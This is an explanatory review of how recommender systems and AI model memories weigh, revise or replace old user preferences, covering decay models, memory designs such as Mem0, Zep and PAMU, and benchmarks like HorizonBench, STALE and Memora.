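Shopping histories contain a lot of short-lived interest. *Preference-Drift-Aware Subsequence Learning and Hierarchical Context Fusion for Long-Sequence Generative Recommendation* (2026) measured how similar the items in 4,997 Taobao users' histories were to each other. Neighbouring items had an average similarity of 0.630, which fell to 0.444 across windows of 20 items. Shuffling the histories reduced the similarity of neighbours to 0.238, still above the 0.112 for random pairs. This pattern suggests a series of temporary interests on top of some lasting taste. Many of the shifts probably aren't changes of taste, since someone who needs a kettle will look at several, buy one and stop.

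Reading tastes seem to be steadier. *Trait, Not State* (2026) compared what people highlighted on a social reading platform at different times. Among 212 readers, the fine-grained pattern that set a person apart was about as strong after 6 to 12 months as within the first month (a ratio of 1.003, with an interval from 0.854 to 1.184). The broad mix of topics drifted by about 13% after one to two years, though this was the only clear change among six comparisons and could be due to chance. By contrast, *Counting How the Seconds Count* (2025) found that TikTok users concentrated on a few topics each day but changed them frequently and never settled. Part of the difference may come from what the researchers counted, since someone can keep moving between topics and still have a consistent taste within each one.

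Researchers can define drift in ways that don't distinguish a change in taste from a lasting taste for novelty. *MEMOIR* (2026) scores Amazon reviewers on changes in the categories they review, changes in their average rating, and the share of items that are new to them. A user who has always enjoyed trying new things would score high on the last measure without having changed.

The longest live test is of *KuaFu* (Hui, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a system for Tencent's advertising and recommendation platform. Tencent's old user profiles covered one year of behaviour and were refreshed monthly, while the new ones cover two years and are refreshed weekly. Tencent kept 5% of users on the old profiles for ten months, and the value of goods sold was 1.37% higher with the new ones (95% confidence interval 0.71 to 2.03%). This is good evidence that the changes together increased sales, but the test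 can't show which of them mattered because the length of history, the refresh rate and the method of summarising behaviour all changed at once.

A commercial gain also doesn't prove that the system understood users better. *ECHO* (2026), which models very long histories on the video app Kuaishou, raised total time in the app by 0.240% in a seven-day test, but people don't always want to spend more time watching videos. Recommenders also influence the behaviour they learn from, and may change users' tastes. Koren notes that Netflix's suggestions drove 60% of its rentals.

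### What carries over to an assistant

Assistants could wait for repeated evidence before revising a profile, as some recommenders do. *PaperFlow* (2026), a recommender for research papers, compares a user's recent topics with her long-term ones and moves between four states: stable, observing, shifting and recovered. A single click can't change the state, and the system limits how much a topic's weight can change in one update. Explicit requests and edits to the profile also count as evidence. Under a similar rule, the vegetarian user's request for lamb might move her diet into the observing state, but it wouldn't erase the record.

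Zalando's results for search suggest that stored tastes help most when a request is vague, such as "find me somewhere nice to eat", and little when the user has asked for something specific, such as lamb.

The formulas transfer less well to assistants, because people click often and with little effort but rarely give instructions. Netflix users in Koren's data had rated 208 films on average, while the donated ChatGPT records held about 26 memory entries per person across all subjects. An assistant that has heard one remark about someone's diet can't tell how quickly that diet changes. Koren's strongest reason for keeping old data at full weight also mostly disappears, because a private memory of one user doesn't help the system model other users.

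Decay gives odd results with so little data. If the January remark is the only record of the user's diet, its weight is in both the numerator and denominator of Ding and Li's formula and cancels out, so the prediction is the same whether the remark is five days or five years old. If she then asks for lamb in June, even for her uncle, a half-life of 100 days makes that request count almost three times as much as the January remark, made 150 days earlier.

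A user can also say things in words that clicks don't show, such as how long an instruction should last and whether it should still hold if she later asks for something else. A recommender treats every action as evidence of what someone likes, so it would average her instruction with her later requests. If she gave the instruction to guard against lapses, averaging would defeat its purpose.

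## How an assistant's memory discounts, revises and replaces old preferences

Recommenders use decay to weigh old evidence against new, so a record's age has no effect when it is the only record. An assistant that has heard one remark about a user's diet instead needs to estimate the probability that the remark is still true.

### A constant rate of change

The simplest model assumes that a preference is equally likely to end on any day, however long the user has held it. Let P(t) be the probability that it still holds a time t after the user last confirmed it, and let λ be the rate at which preferences of this kind end. Then

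$$\frac{dP}{dt}=-\lambda P,\quad P(0)=1\quad\Rightarrow\quad P(t)=e^{-\lambda t}$$

The half-life h is the time at which this probability reaches one half. Solving e^(−λh) = 1/2 gives h = ln 2/λ, or about 0.69/λ.

When the user confirms the preference, P returns to 1 and t resets to zero. Suppose diets have a half-life of six months. A diet the user mentioned in January has a 56% chance of still holding in June, five months later. If she confirmed it in April, the chance in June is 79%.

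The rate can differ greatly between preferences. The table compares a peanut allergy, with λ at 2% a year, with a taste in background music for work, which has a half-life of six months. The rates are invented, but the contrast is realistic.

| Time since confirmed | Allergy | Music | Both, with a shared half-life of two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 99.8% | 89% | 97% |
| 6 months | 99% | 50% | 84% |
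| 2 years | 96% | 6% | 50% |
| 5 years | 90% | 0.1% | 18% |

With the shared rate, an assistant that dropped each record when its chance of still being true fell to 50% would forget the allergy and the music on the same day. A slower rate would keep the allergy on record for longer, but it would also keep the old music for decades. Separate rates for each category help, but the assistant also has to consider how much harm a mistake could do. It should avoid peanuts even if the chance that the user is still allergic is only 10%, whereas the user can easily skip a wrong song.

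How long a preference lasts also varies between users within a category. Suppose half of users have a half-life of three months for their favourite genre, and the other half have one of four years. After a year, 45% of the recorded favourites are still correct, and 93% of those belong to the steadier group. If a user confirms her favourite genre at that point, it has a 79% chance of lasting another year. After a confirmation, the assistant should therefore assume a longer half-life for that preference, as well as measuring its age from the new date.

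### What a user's silence shows

The clock should start when the user last confirmed a preference, but a system may only know when she last mentioned it. These can be very different, because people have little reason to mention a preference that the assistant is already serving. Bayes' rule shows how much her silence should count:

$$\frac{P(\text{holds}\mid\text{silence})}{P(\text{changed}\mid\text{silence})}=\frac{P(\text{holds})}{P(\text{changed})}\times\frac{P(\text{silence}\mid\text{holds})}{P(\text{silence}\mid\text{changed})}$$

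Suppose an assistant has kept suggesting vegetarian restaurants to a user who hasn't mentioned her diet for months. Given the age of the record, there is a 70% chance that she is still vegetarian. If she is, she has nothing to correct, so the probability of silence might be 95%. If she has gone back to meat, she would probably have objected by now, so the probability of silence might be 40%. The odds that she is still vegetarian are then (0.70 × 0.95)/(0.30 × 0.40), or about 5.5 to 1. This raises the probability from 70% to 85%, whereas decay based on the last mention would have lowered it.

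This depends on the user being able to see what the assistant is doing. If the assistant leaves steakhouses off its lists without saying so, a user whose preference has changed may not notice. If there is a 90% chance that such a user says nothing, the probability stays at about 71%.

A user's silence is better evidence that a preference has changed when the assistant can act on that preference only if asked. A runner who asked for a new route every Saturday but hasn't asked since March has probably stopped running, or at least stopped needing routes.

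### Forgetting curves and recency scores

Zhong, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *MemoryBank*, gave an AI companion a forgetting curve. They based it on the work of the psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus, who measured how quickly people forget what they have learned. The share of a memory that remains is

$$R=e^{-t/S}$$

The strength S starts at 1. Each time the companion recalls the memory in a conversation, S rises by 1 and t resets to zero. This is the constant-rate model with λ = 1/S, so the half-life grows with each recall, as it should after a confirmation.

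However, recalling a preference doesn't confirm that it still holds, and how fast people forget things has little to do with how often they change their minds. If t is in days, retention of an allergy the user mentioned once falls to 0.09% after a week, while retention of a television series recalled ten times is still 53% a week after the last recall. Zhong and colleagues wanted to make a companion seem more natural, and they describe the model as exploratory and highly simplified. Using the same curve to decide whether a dietary restriction still applies would be a mistake.

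*Generative Agents* (2023), a simulation of 25 characters in a small town, ranks each character's memories for retrieval by adding scores for recency, importance and relevance, with equal weights. The recency score is multiplied by 0.995 for every hour of game time since the memory was last retrieved, which gives it a half-life of just under six days. A language model rates each memory's importance from 1 to 10 when the system creates it, so a memory of a breakup can outrank a more recent memory of breakfast.

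The importance score partly solves the problem of the shared rate. But the system also rescales recency so that the newest memory gets 1 and the oldest gets 0. The recency score therefore shows which memory is older, but two records would get the same 1 and 0 whether they were made a week or five years apart.

Memory software for assistants still uses recency scores. Redis' *Recency boost* has two adjustable half-lives, one counted from a memory's creation and one from its last access. Mem0's *Memory Decay* describes an optional feature of its commercial memory service. The feature multiplies a memory's relevance score by 1.5 just after use and by as little as 0.3 after many months without use. It treats all categories alike, though Mem0 plans to let some, such as health, carry more weight.

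The strongest boost from this factor is five times the weakest, so it can outweigh relevance, although Mem0 says the factor's limits stop it from ever doing so. A memory with a relevance of 0.2 that was used a moment ago scores 0.30, while a long-idle memory with a relevance of 0.9 scores 0.27. If the idle memory is the peanut allergy, the model might not see it when choosing a restaurant.

None of these systems measures how long it has been since the user last confirmed a preference. In those that count from the last retrieval, each question about dinner can retrieve the record that the user is vegetarian and reset its age, even if the user has been eating meat for a year. A system could avoid this by storing the date it last used a preference separately from the date the user last confirmed it.

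### Overwriting

Another approach is to replace a record when new information contradicts it. Chhikara, Khant and colleagues (2025), in *Mem0*, described an early version of the service that worked this way. After each exchange, a language model extracts possible facts. For each one, the system finds the ten most similar memories, and the model chooses one of four operations:

- ADD stores a fact that has no equivalent in memory.
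- UPDATE replaces a memory with a fuller version.
- DELETE removes a memory that the new fact contradicts.
- NOOP changes nothing.

This keeps the memory short and usually free of contradictions, but a single misreading can erase a correct record. If the model takes the request for lamb as evidence that the user is no longer vegetarian, it deletes the January record, and learning about the uncle later won't restore it.

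When a new fact contradicts an old one, the published algorithm deletes the old memory but has no step that adds the new fact. An assistant that followed it exactly would have no seat preference on record for a user who switched from window seats to aisle seats. The actual software may have handled this differently.

Mem0 stopped overwriting and deleting old records in April 2026. *Introducing The Token-Efficient Memory Algorithm* (2026) says that overwrites sometimes erased key information and deletions removed facts that would have been useful later. The new version only adds records, so if a user moves from New York to San Francisco, it keeps both cities. Mem0's scores rose on its own tests, but the release also changed how the system searches, so the higher scores don't show how much keeping old records helped.

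If an assistant saves new preferences without deleting the old ones they contradict, a later search can return both. For example, "User is vegetarian" and "User eats meat" can both reach the context, and the model then has to infer which is current.

### Dated facts

Dates make that decision easier. *Zep* (Rasmussen, Paliychuk and colleagues, 2025) describes a memory system that stores facts as links in a graph, for example between a user and a diet. Each link has four timestamps: when the fact became true, when it stopped being true, when the system added it, and when the system marked it as no longer valid.

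Suppose the user says in June that she has been eating meat since April. A language model compares this with related facts and finds that it contradicts the January record. The system then sets the end of the old fact to the start of the new one:

$$t_{\text{invalid}}(\text{vegetarian})=t_{\text{valid}}(\text{eats meat})=\text{April}$$

It also records that it learned this in June, so the assistant can correctly answer that she was vegetarian in February and explain why it still suggested a vegetarian restaurant in May.

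When two facts conflict, Zep always gives priority to the newer one. This is usually sensible, but if the system misreads a request made for someone else as the user's own preference, it wrongly replaces the old preference, just as overwriting would. However, Zep keeps the old record, so the system can restore it.

A more common failure may be that an old preference stays in memory because nothing contradicts it. If a user's taste for spicy food fades over a year and she never says so, the record has no end date. *PersonaMem-v3* (2026), which examined 1,554 histories of users' interests, argues that memory should also record the direction of a preference, evidence against it and the conditions that would end it. For example, a system that stored "until my marathon in October" with a preference could close the record after the race without waiting for a contradiction.

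Dates also help only if the system uses them. *Beyond Dialogue Time* (2026) criticises Zep for ignoring time when it retrieves memories. That is a fair criticism of the search, but Zep passes each fact's dates to the model with the text, so the model can still reject expired facts.

An assistant also needs to be able to retrieve a correction soon after the user makes it. A user who has just announced a new diet would expect it to apply to dinner that evening. Chhikara and colleagues reported that searches made just after they had added memories to Zep often failed and worked better several hours later. They developed Mem0, which competes with Zep, so this finding needs independent confirmation.

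### Rewriting the whole profile

Some systems, including ChatGPT's current memory, periodically rewrite a profile of the user instead of editing separate records. MemoryBank partly works this way. A language model summarises each day's conversations into observations about the user's personality, then combines these into an overall portrait.

A rewrite can catch gradual changes that never produce a contradiction, such as the year of increasingly mild recipes. But summaries tend to lose the conditions attached to preferences, and MemoryBank's instruction to write a "highly concise and general" overall portrait makes this more likely.

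These losses add up if each new profile is based on the last one. Suppose the profile says that the user is vegetarian for a month, and each rewrite has a 95% chance of keeping the words "for a month". After 30 rewrites, the chance that those words remain is 21%. Rebuilding the profile from the original conversations each time avoids this, but the model has to read far more text.

### Preference-Aware Memory Update

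Sun, Zhang and Zeng (2026), in *Preference-Aware Memory Update for Long-Term LLM Agents*, published in the Findings of the ACL, a leading venue for language research, combine a time window with decay. Their method, PAMU, tracks five features of style: tone, length, emotion, density of information and formality. Let p_t be a feature's value at turn t of a conversation. The method computes

$$\mathrm{SW}_t=\frac{1}{W}\sum_{i=t-W+1}^{t}p_i,\qquad \mathrm{EMA}_t=\beta\,\mathrm{EMA}_{t-1}+(1-\beta)\,p_t$$

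$$\hat w_t=\alpha\,\mathrm{SW}_t+(1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{EMA}_t$$

SW is the average over the last W turns, and EMA is a running average in which older turns gradually lose weight. The estimate ŵ mixes the two using a learned weight α. If the averages differ enough, relative to their usual variation, the system treats this as a change in preference. It then turns the estimates into words such as "serious" or "brief" and adds them to the model's instructions.

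In the paper's example, a user asks for something short and funny and then turns to a serious task. The formality readings over five turns are 0.15, 0.17, 0.48, 0.80 and 0.85. With illustrative settings of a three-turn window, β = 0.8 and equal weights, the short-term average ends at 0.71, the long-term average at 0.44 and the combined estimate at 0.57. PAMU would label this "moderate", although the last two readings were high. A shorter window would react faster but also follow one-off requests more closely.

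According to the 2025 preprint by Sun and colleagues, the system takes three of its five readings (length, density and formality) from the assistant's own replies, so these three don't measure the user. If the assistant writes long answers and the user puts up with them, the system records a preference for long answers and prompts the assistant to write more of them.

The main test added PAMU to four existing memory systems and asked factual questions about long conversations. With a LLaMA 7B model, the best of the four improved from 17.55 to 23.23 on questions about time, as measured by overlap with the correct answer. With a smaller Qwen model, the same system improved only from 17.24 to 17.93 on questions that needed just one session.

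These gains are weak evidence about how the systems handle changed preferences. A record of tone and length contains no dates, so I don't see how it could help a model remember when something happened. The style instructions may only have made the wording closer to the reference answers. Sun and colleagues also tested a fixed style, averaged over the first five turns, on the questions about time. By my calculation from their figures, this kept more than half of the improvement in three of the four systems, without later updates.

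The direct test of PAMU on changing preferences used the conversation about the serious task. Human judges rated how well the replies matched the user's wishes at 4.5 out of 5 with PAMU and 2.2 without it. But the user says outright that she has a serious task and wants more detail, so the change is easy to detect. It also happens within a few minutes, and she may want jokes again once the task is done.

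### Learning what to update

Other methods train a model to decide what to change. *Uni-Mem* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to train a memory manager to search, create, update and delete records, rewarding it for good outcomes. This training is difficult because a decision to delete something in January may not affect an answer until June. *Memory-R2* (2026) addresses the problem of identifying which earlier decisions contributed to a good outcome.

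Learned systems still depend on their designers' instructions about what to keep. In an example from *AtomMem* (2026), the manager finds two entries naming different partners for the same person and deletes the older one. *Memory-R2* instructs its manager to delete an entry only if new information proves it false, not just because it is outdated.

*HabitusMem* (2026) defines the ideal memory as the text that minimises the expected loss from the assistant's next decision, given the probabilities the system assigns to the user's possible current preferences. This addresses the peanut problem, because even a small chance of an allergy can produce a large expected loss. The definition also separates whether a record is true from whether it is useful. For example, a user's enjoyment of gardening is relevant to planning a weekend but not to booking a train ticket, even if the record is certainly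 true.

The system trains a language model on examples of good memories rather than calculating this loss for every possible text. The model learns to write records suited to the user's history and request, so it can handle allergies only as reliably as the examples do.

*Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (2026) relies on corrections from the user. The agent acts on its estimate of her preferences and revises it after feedback, for instance when her favourite drink changes. Such feedback comes much closer than retrieval does to confirming a preference. Like silence, it fails as confirmation when the user can't see that the agent has relied on an old preference.

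### Deleting old preferences or marking them as past

When a system deletes an old preference, it also loses the evidence that the user changed. It can no longer estimate how often her tastes change, or detect that she becomes vegetarian every January and stops every spring. It may also be unable to interpret a request for "the kind of place I used to like".

A change in preference can be the most useful thing for an assistant to remember. *TransMem* (2026) stores each change as a separate record because the text that explains it often isn't the most similar to the user's question. For example, a search about dinner will find "loves steakhouses" but might miss "cutting down on red meat after a blood test". A record linking the two would show the model that the second replaced the first.

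Keeping everything also has drawbacks. Mem0 warns developers that the number of memories will keep growing, and suggests expiry dates or periodic cleaning for those with limited storage. Old preferences also take up space in the context that current ones could use. If an old record reaches the model without its end date, the model may treat it as current.

For most changed preferences, keeping a dated record seems better than deleting it, because the system can correct a mistaken end date but can't recover a deleted record. Records that were never true, such as the mistaken interest in parenting advice, have no value as history. *HabitusMem* also distinguishes a preference that a later one has replaced from one that the user has asked the assistant to stop using. A preference the user has restricted may still be true, so the system has to record the restriction instead of marking the preference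 as past.

Mem0 has since moved towards dated records. Mem0's *The Token-Efficient Memory Algorithm Now Has Temporal Reasoning* (2026) describes a label that links records about the same changing fact, so that adding a new record gives the old one an end date. Putting the date in the text as well would give some protection if the label is lost, because "Was vegetarian from January to April 2026" is hard to mistake for a current preference, even if it is the only record the model receives.

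## Tests of whether assistants notice that a preference has changed

A memory system can store an end date for an old preference only if it notices that the preference has ended. Take the user who liked late dinners until she had a baby. When she asks for a table on Friday, her assistant has to recall both the old preference and the baby, infer that she probably wants to eat earlier now, and look for a table at six.

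An assistant can fail at any of these steps. It may never retrieve the user's remark about the baby, or it may retrieve the remark without connecting it to dinner. It may also answer correctly when asked whether she still eats late, but then book a table for nine o'clock. Older memory tests mostly measured recall, but several recent ones also measure whether the assistant infers a change and acts on it.

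### One question from HorizonBench

HorizonBench, the test by Li and colleagues, uses simulated users, each with about six months of conversations. A program sets each user's preferences and when they change, and language models then write the conversations to match. The researchers therefore know when each preference changed and which event caused it, which they could not know for certain with real users.

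One simulated user, Mei Ling Chen, runs a restaurant in Philadelphia. After a breakup in September, she tells the assistant that she wants someone to listen rather than lecture. She likes its description of artisans restoring a mural and asks for more stories like it. Over the next two months, she has a fire at the restaurant and wins a national heritage award, among other events. By the end of November, the program has changed her preferred form of support from stories to step-by-step plans.

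On 4 December the user is preparing for a radio debate about the rezoning of her block and asks for a "confidence jolt". The model being tested must choose one of five replies: an inspiring story, a three-step plan, a series of reflective questions, some quick tips, or open-ended empathy. The plan is the correct answer, and the story matches her outdated preference.

This answer is debatable. She wanted stories when she was grieving, and she may want something different before a debate without having changed. Quick tips also seem to suit a request for a "jolt" at least as well as a plan does.

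In a check of 60 questions by Li and colleagues, the majority of three human annotators chose the recorded new preference 86.7% of the time. Most of the recorded answers are therefore reasonable, but the annotators had an easier task than the models. They knew which preference to consider and what it had been, saw the user's messages about the relevant event, and chose between short descriptions instead of full replies. Asking what the user prefers after an event also hints that something has changed.

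The program labels a preference "stale" when the user hasn't mentioned it for a set time, 30 days by default, whether or not it has changed. It would label a peanut allergy last mentioned in spring "stale" even though the user is still allergic.

### How 25 models scored

The November 2026 revision of HorizonBench has 4,245 questions about 360 users. The history for each question averages 163,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read), roughly the length of a 400-page book. Claude Opus 4.5 did best of the 25 models in the main test, with 52.8% of its answers correct. Ten models scored below the 20% expected from random guessing.

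A model can do worse than guessing because of how Li and colleagues filtered the questions. They gave each candidate question to five models without the full history and kept it only if all five answered incorrectly, which left 9.4% of the 45,006 candidates. The filter removes questions that a model could answer from the options alone, but it also selects questions where the correct reply looks less appealing than the others. When Li and colleagues required only three of the five models to be wrong, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 73.7%. The 52.8% figure is therefore a poor estimate of how often an assistant would be right in ordinary use.

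All 25 models did worse on changed preferences than on unchanged ones, but the average difference was only 2.7 percentage points (25.1% against 27.9%). Models that can't identify even unchanged preferences must have problems other than failing to notice changes, such as difficulty finding the relevant remarks in a very long history.

Li and colleagues also counted how often a wrong answer was the outdated option. The average was 29.2%, and every model tested was above the 25% expected if errors were spread evenly over the four wrong options. Three models had generated the conversations, and nearly all of the excess came from those generated by OpenAI's o3, where the share was 38.2%. It was 25.7% and 24.6% in the other two sets, which contain 77% of the questions. A model that had forgotten everything about the user would also choose the outdated option in 25% of its errors, so there is little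 sign in those two sets that models were recalling the old preference and failing to update it.

The evidence that assistants fail to notice a changed preference is stronger when the user has mentioned the preference recently. When Li and colleagues generated histories in which the last mention came within two weeks of the question, the outdated option made up 47.7% of errors, and the gap between changed and unchanged preferences grew to 5.7 points. We would expect this if recall became easier but inferring the change did not, though only 233 of these questions involved a changed preference.

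Emotional support, collaborative storytelling and romantic conversation account for about three-quarters of the occasions that HorizonBench's program samples. The benchmark therefore mainly tests whether an assistant notices changes in how someone wants a companion to talk to them. Its results may not predict how well an assistant would notice other changes, such as a new diet.

### Adding one sentence that states the change

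In a separate experiment, Li and colleagues investigated whether models fail because they can't find the evidence or because they don't draw the right conclusion from it. For 200 questions about changed preferences, they cut each history down to the conversations expressing the old preference, the one about the life event, and any later ones expressing the new preference. In another version, they added a sentence in which the user explicitly states her new preference. They tested two newer models that were not among the 25, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

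| What the model read | GPT-6 Astra | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|
| Full history | 28.5% | 63.5% |
| Relevant conversations only | 27.0% | 58.0% |
| Relevant conversations and a sentence stating the change | 49.0% | 69.0% |

Removing more than 95% of the text in a typical history didn't help GPT-6 Astra or Gemini 4 Argon, so finding the evidence can't have been the main difficulty. Stating the change in preference raised Astra's accuracy by 22 points (95% confidence interval 14.5 to 29.5) and Argon's by 11 points (3 to 19).

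The evidence that stating the change helps is stronger for GPT-6 Astra than for Gemini 4 Argon. As a control, Li and colleagues added an irrelevant sentence about clearing out an email inbox. This made almost no difference to GPT-6 Astra's score, but Gemini 4 Argon's rose by 4.6 points (interval 0.0 to 9.2), so some of its 11-point gain when the change was stated may not be due to that information. On the 109 questions where the life event was the only sign of a change, GPT-6 Astra scored 20.2%, about the same as guessing. It scored 46.8% when the change was stated.

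Even after reading what the user now wanted, GPT-6 Astra was wrong about half the time and Gemini 4 Argon almost a third of the time. Some of these errors must be failures to act on a known preference. Others may come from the questions, because a reply doesn't always make clear which preference it expresses. When the two models read the replies one at a time, they identified the intended preference about 82% of the time.

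These results are a problem for memory systems that search for text similar to the user's request. When Li and colleagues replaced the full history with ten messages found by a standard keyword search, Claude Opus 4.5's score on the changed preferences fell from 52.1% to 42.2%. The search found the conversation about the life event for 18.5% of questions, while picking messages at random found it for 22.1%. This makes sense because a conversation about a restaurant fire, for example, is unlikely to mention how the owner likes to be encouraged.

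Taking notes didn't help either. Li and colleagues had the two newer models read the relevant conversations and write up to 400 words of notes, including any preference that had changed and why. When the models answered from these notes, GPT-6 Astra's score fell from 27.0% to 21.5% and Gemini 4 Argon's from 58.0% to 42.0%. A system that stores a separate record of each change would have the same difficulty, because it must infer a change before recording it.

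### Noticing a change and acting on it

*STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tests separately whether an assistant recognises a change and whether it acts on it. Each of the 400 scenarios contains an early remark and a later one that, given common knowledge, makes the first out of date, though no message says so. The two remarks are placed among other conversations in histories of up to 150,000 tokens.

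The scenarios cover two kinds of implicit conflict. In one, both remarks are about the same thing, as when a user who lives in Seattle later mentions setting up utilities for a new apartment in Portland. In the other, a change in one part of the user's life affects another, as when a user who cycles to work breaks a leg playing basketball.

For each scenario, Chao and colleagues used three probes, which would look like this for the cyclist:

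- a direct question, such as whether the user still commutes by bike;
- a request with a false premise, such as a maintenance plan "since the user rides a bike every day";
- an ordinary request, such as a commute plan for this week.

The table gives the percentage of correct responses, with conflicts within a subject before the slash and conflicts across subjects after it. Another language model judged the responses and agreed with human judges 95.8% of the time.

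| System | Direct question | False premise | Ordinary request | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92 / 69 | 30 / 14 | 71 / 55 | 55.2 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76 / 42 | 4 / 3.5 | 39 / 23 | 31.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 35 / 9 | 2 / 2 | 29 / 17 | 15.7 |
| GPT-4o mini | 30 / 9.5 | 0 / 0 | 11 / 1.5 | 8.7 |
| LightMem, using GPT-4o mini | 52.5 / 21.5 | 1 / 0.5 | 23.5 / 7.5 | 17.8 |
| CUPMem, using GPT-4o mini | 91 / 89 | 78 / 75 | 32 / 43 | 68.0 |

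Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best score of the existing systems. In same-subject conflicts, it recognised that the old information was out of date in 92% of direct questions, but used the new information in only 71% of ordinary requests. The drop was larger for Qwen3.5-27B, from 76% to 39%. An assistant can therefore answer correctly when asked whether a user can still ride her bike, yet include bike rides when it plans her week.

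The very low scores for false premises are harder to interpret. If a user says that she rides every day, that statement is more recent evidence than the remark about her broken leg, and she may well have recovered. Accepting the premise would then be reasonable, although asking about the leg would be better.

Some of the answers marked as correct are also uncertain. In one scenario, a user has got used to the pace of life in Portland and later finds a bark scorpion in a boot after dry heat drove it indoors. The assistant is supposed to infer that the user no longer lives in Portland, but a holiday in Arizona would explain the scorpion just as well.

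Chao and colleagues examined the memory system LightMem in detail and found that it often retrieved the right evidence but failed to use it. For direct questions, it retrieved the newer remark 77.5% of the time, but 56.1% of its answers in those cases were wrong. Part of the problem arose when LightMem stored the newer remark. It found the corresponding old entry 60.5% of the time, but classified only 3.3% of the entries it found as needing an update. Both versions then stayed in memory with nothing to show which was current.

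When new information arrives, CUPMem, a prototype by the same researchers, checks whether its stored entries are still current. It first looks for entries that the information might affect, including those on related subjects. If a user reports a broken leg, for example, it would check entries on exercise and commuting as well as health. A language model then decides whether to keep each old entry, mark it as out of date, replace it, or record that the current state is unknown. When the user later makes a request, the system bases its reply on active entries and treats outdated ones only as history.

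CUPMem raised GPT-4o mini's overall score from 8.7% to 68.0%, mostly through gains on direct questions and false premises. On ordinary requests, which are closest to how people use an assistant, it scored only 32% and 43%, well below Gemini 3.1 Pro. The comparison is a little unfair because CUPMem used a much weaker model, but it does mean that recording a change correctly isn't enough to make the assistant act on it. CUPMem also relies on a fixed list of subjects, so it may miss changes outside that list.

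### Longer histories with many changes

Each STALE scenario contains a single change, but a user may change many things over several months. *From Recall to Forgetting* (Uddin, Shubham and colleagues, 2026) introduced Memora, a test with ten simulated professionals whose conversation histories cover a week, a month or a quarter. The quarterly histories average 1,991 conversations and 1,171 changes to what a correct memory should contain, and 37% of those changes are updates or deletions.

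Most memory tests reward an answer for including the right information, even if it also includes something obsolete. Memora's metric, Forgetting-Aware Memory Accuracy (FAMA), subtracts a penalty:

$$\mathrm{FAMA}=\max\big(0,\ \mathrm{MPA}-\lambda(1-\mathrm{FAA})\big),\qquad \lambda=\frac{N_{\text{forget}}}{N_{\text{presence}}+N_{\text{forget}}}$$

MPA is the share of required current facts that the answer includes, and FAA is the share of obsolete facts that it leaves out. The two N's are the numbers of facts to leave out and to include. Suppose an answer should include three current facts and leave out one obsolete one. If it contains all four, it scores 1 − ¼ = 0.75. The penalty here is small, so an answer that mixes current and abandoned preferences can still score well.

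Uddin and colleagues tested four language models that read as much of the history as would fit, and six systems that build a separate memory. MemoBase, the best system at recommending over a week, scored 68.9 out of 100, but only 45.6 over a quarter. Across Memora's three tasks (remembering, reasoning and recommending), the six systems lost an average of 18.2 points out of 300 to the penalty over a week and 29.5 over a quarter. They used more obsolete information as they stored more.

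With longer histories, the average penalty for the models without a separate memory fell from 32.6 to 17.8 points. This was because the histories no longer fit in the models' context, not because the models had become better at recognising changes. Many old preferences had dropped out, along with information that was still needed.

Uddin and colleagues also examined 25 wrong recommendations by the system that did best at this task. Outdated memories caused 16 of the errors, and incomplete retrieval caused 7. In one case, a user had moved from non-fiction to contemporary fiction, but the system suggested a historical biography. These errors occurred even though users in Memora usually say what has changed. One fan of Christopher Nolan's films, for example, says that he is getting bored of them and has been enjoying comedies. However, all six memory systems used GPT-4o mini to write their answers,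 and a stronger model might have made better use of the same memories.

In *DynamicMem*, Xie, Zhou and colleagues tested memory systems on simulated users' behaviour instead of conversations. Each user has 15 months of activity across 16 apps, averaging 2.2 million tokens. The memory system has to work out preferences, and changes such as a gradual move towards healthier food, from many small actions. Every three months, it fills in a profile of the user's current state and responds to requests that mention only a time and place. On a Sunday morning, for example, it might have to write a reminder for the user's usual grocery trip.

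Profile scores fell by 4.4 to 16.7 points across all five memory systems between the first checkpoint and the last. Preferences accounted for most of the decline. Habits stayed roughly stable, probably because habits such as a weekly grocery trip regularly leave new evidence. Four of the five systems scored higher on responding to requests at the end than at the start, so a less accurate profile doesn't necessarily make every task worse.

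Xie and colleagues also scored unchanged facts separately from facts that had just changed, and no system did well on both. Systems that only added new records picked up changes quickly but lost track of older facts. Those that merged and summarised records kept stable facts better but mixed old and new versions together.

Xie and colleagues blame the memory system for more than 93% of failures, because the answering model had received complete and unambiguous evidence in only 2 to 7% of them. This seems to contradict HorizonBench, where supplying the relevant conversations didn't help. Part of the difference is that Xie and colleagues count it as a memory failure when a system delivers both the old and new versions of a fact, even though a better answering model might have worked out which was current. Memory systems often fail to deliver the evidence, and even with it, models often draw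 the wrong conclusion.

### OpenAI's scores for ChatGPT

The published tests run memory software and models in a laboratory setting, and none of them tests ChatGPT's own memory. OpenAI has run its own evaluations, with these results according to The Decoder:

- Recall of facts about the user rose from 41.5% in 2024 to 67.9% in 2025 and 82.8% with the 2026 system.
- Following preferences rose from 31.4% to 71.3%.
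- Freshness rose from 52.2% in 2025 to 75.1% in 2026.

These scores come from the product's own developer, and nobody outside the company has replicated them. The freshness test uses prompts where the passage of time affects the correct answer, and the new system still fails a quarter of them. Even a high score would be weak evidence that the system notices changes like Mei Ling Chen's, which have no date, unlike the end of the Singapore trip.

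The preference test may reward an assistant for relying on outdated preferences. In OpenAI's example, a user who once said she was vegetarian asks for meal ideas, and the correct response is to suggest vegetarian dishes. An assistant that always applied stored preferences would do well on this test, even if the user had gone back to eating meat.

### False alarms

An assistant can also infer a change that hasn't happened. Every scenario in STALE contains a change, so a system could do well on the direct questions by treating all old information as out of date. CUPMem's 91% may reflect accurate detection of changes, a tendency to assume them, or both. HorizonBench is a better test for this mistake because 41% of its questions concern preferences that haven't changed.

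Even HorizonBench, where 59% of cases involve a changed preference, probably has too few cases without a change. In the human study that Li and colleagues used to set up their simulation, only 17.5% of events came with a large change in several related preferences. Suppose an assistant detects 90% of real changes and wrongly infers a change in 10% of the other cases. If 59% of cases involve a change, 93% of the changes it infers will be real. If only 17.5% do, 66% will be real. An assistant tuned to do well on a test where most preferences change would often discard preferences that real users still had.

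Some apparent changes in preference are only differences between situations. For example, a user who likes jokes may not want them in a condolence letter. Two other tests, BenchPreS and PairPref, check whether assistants apply preferences in the wrong context.

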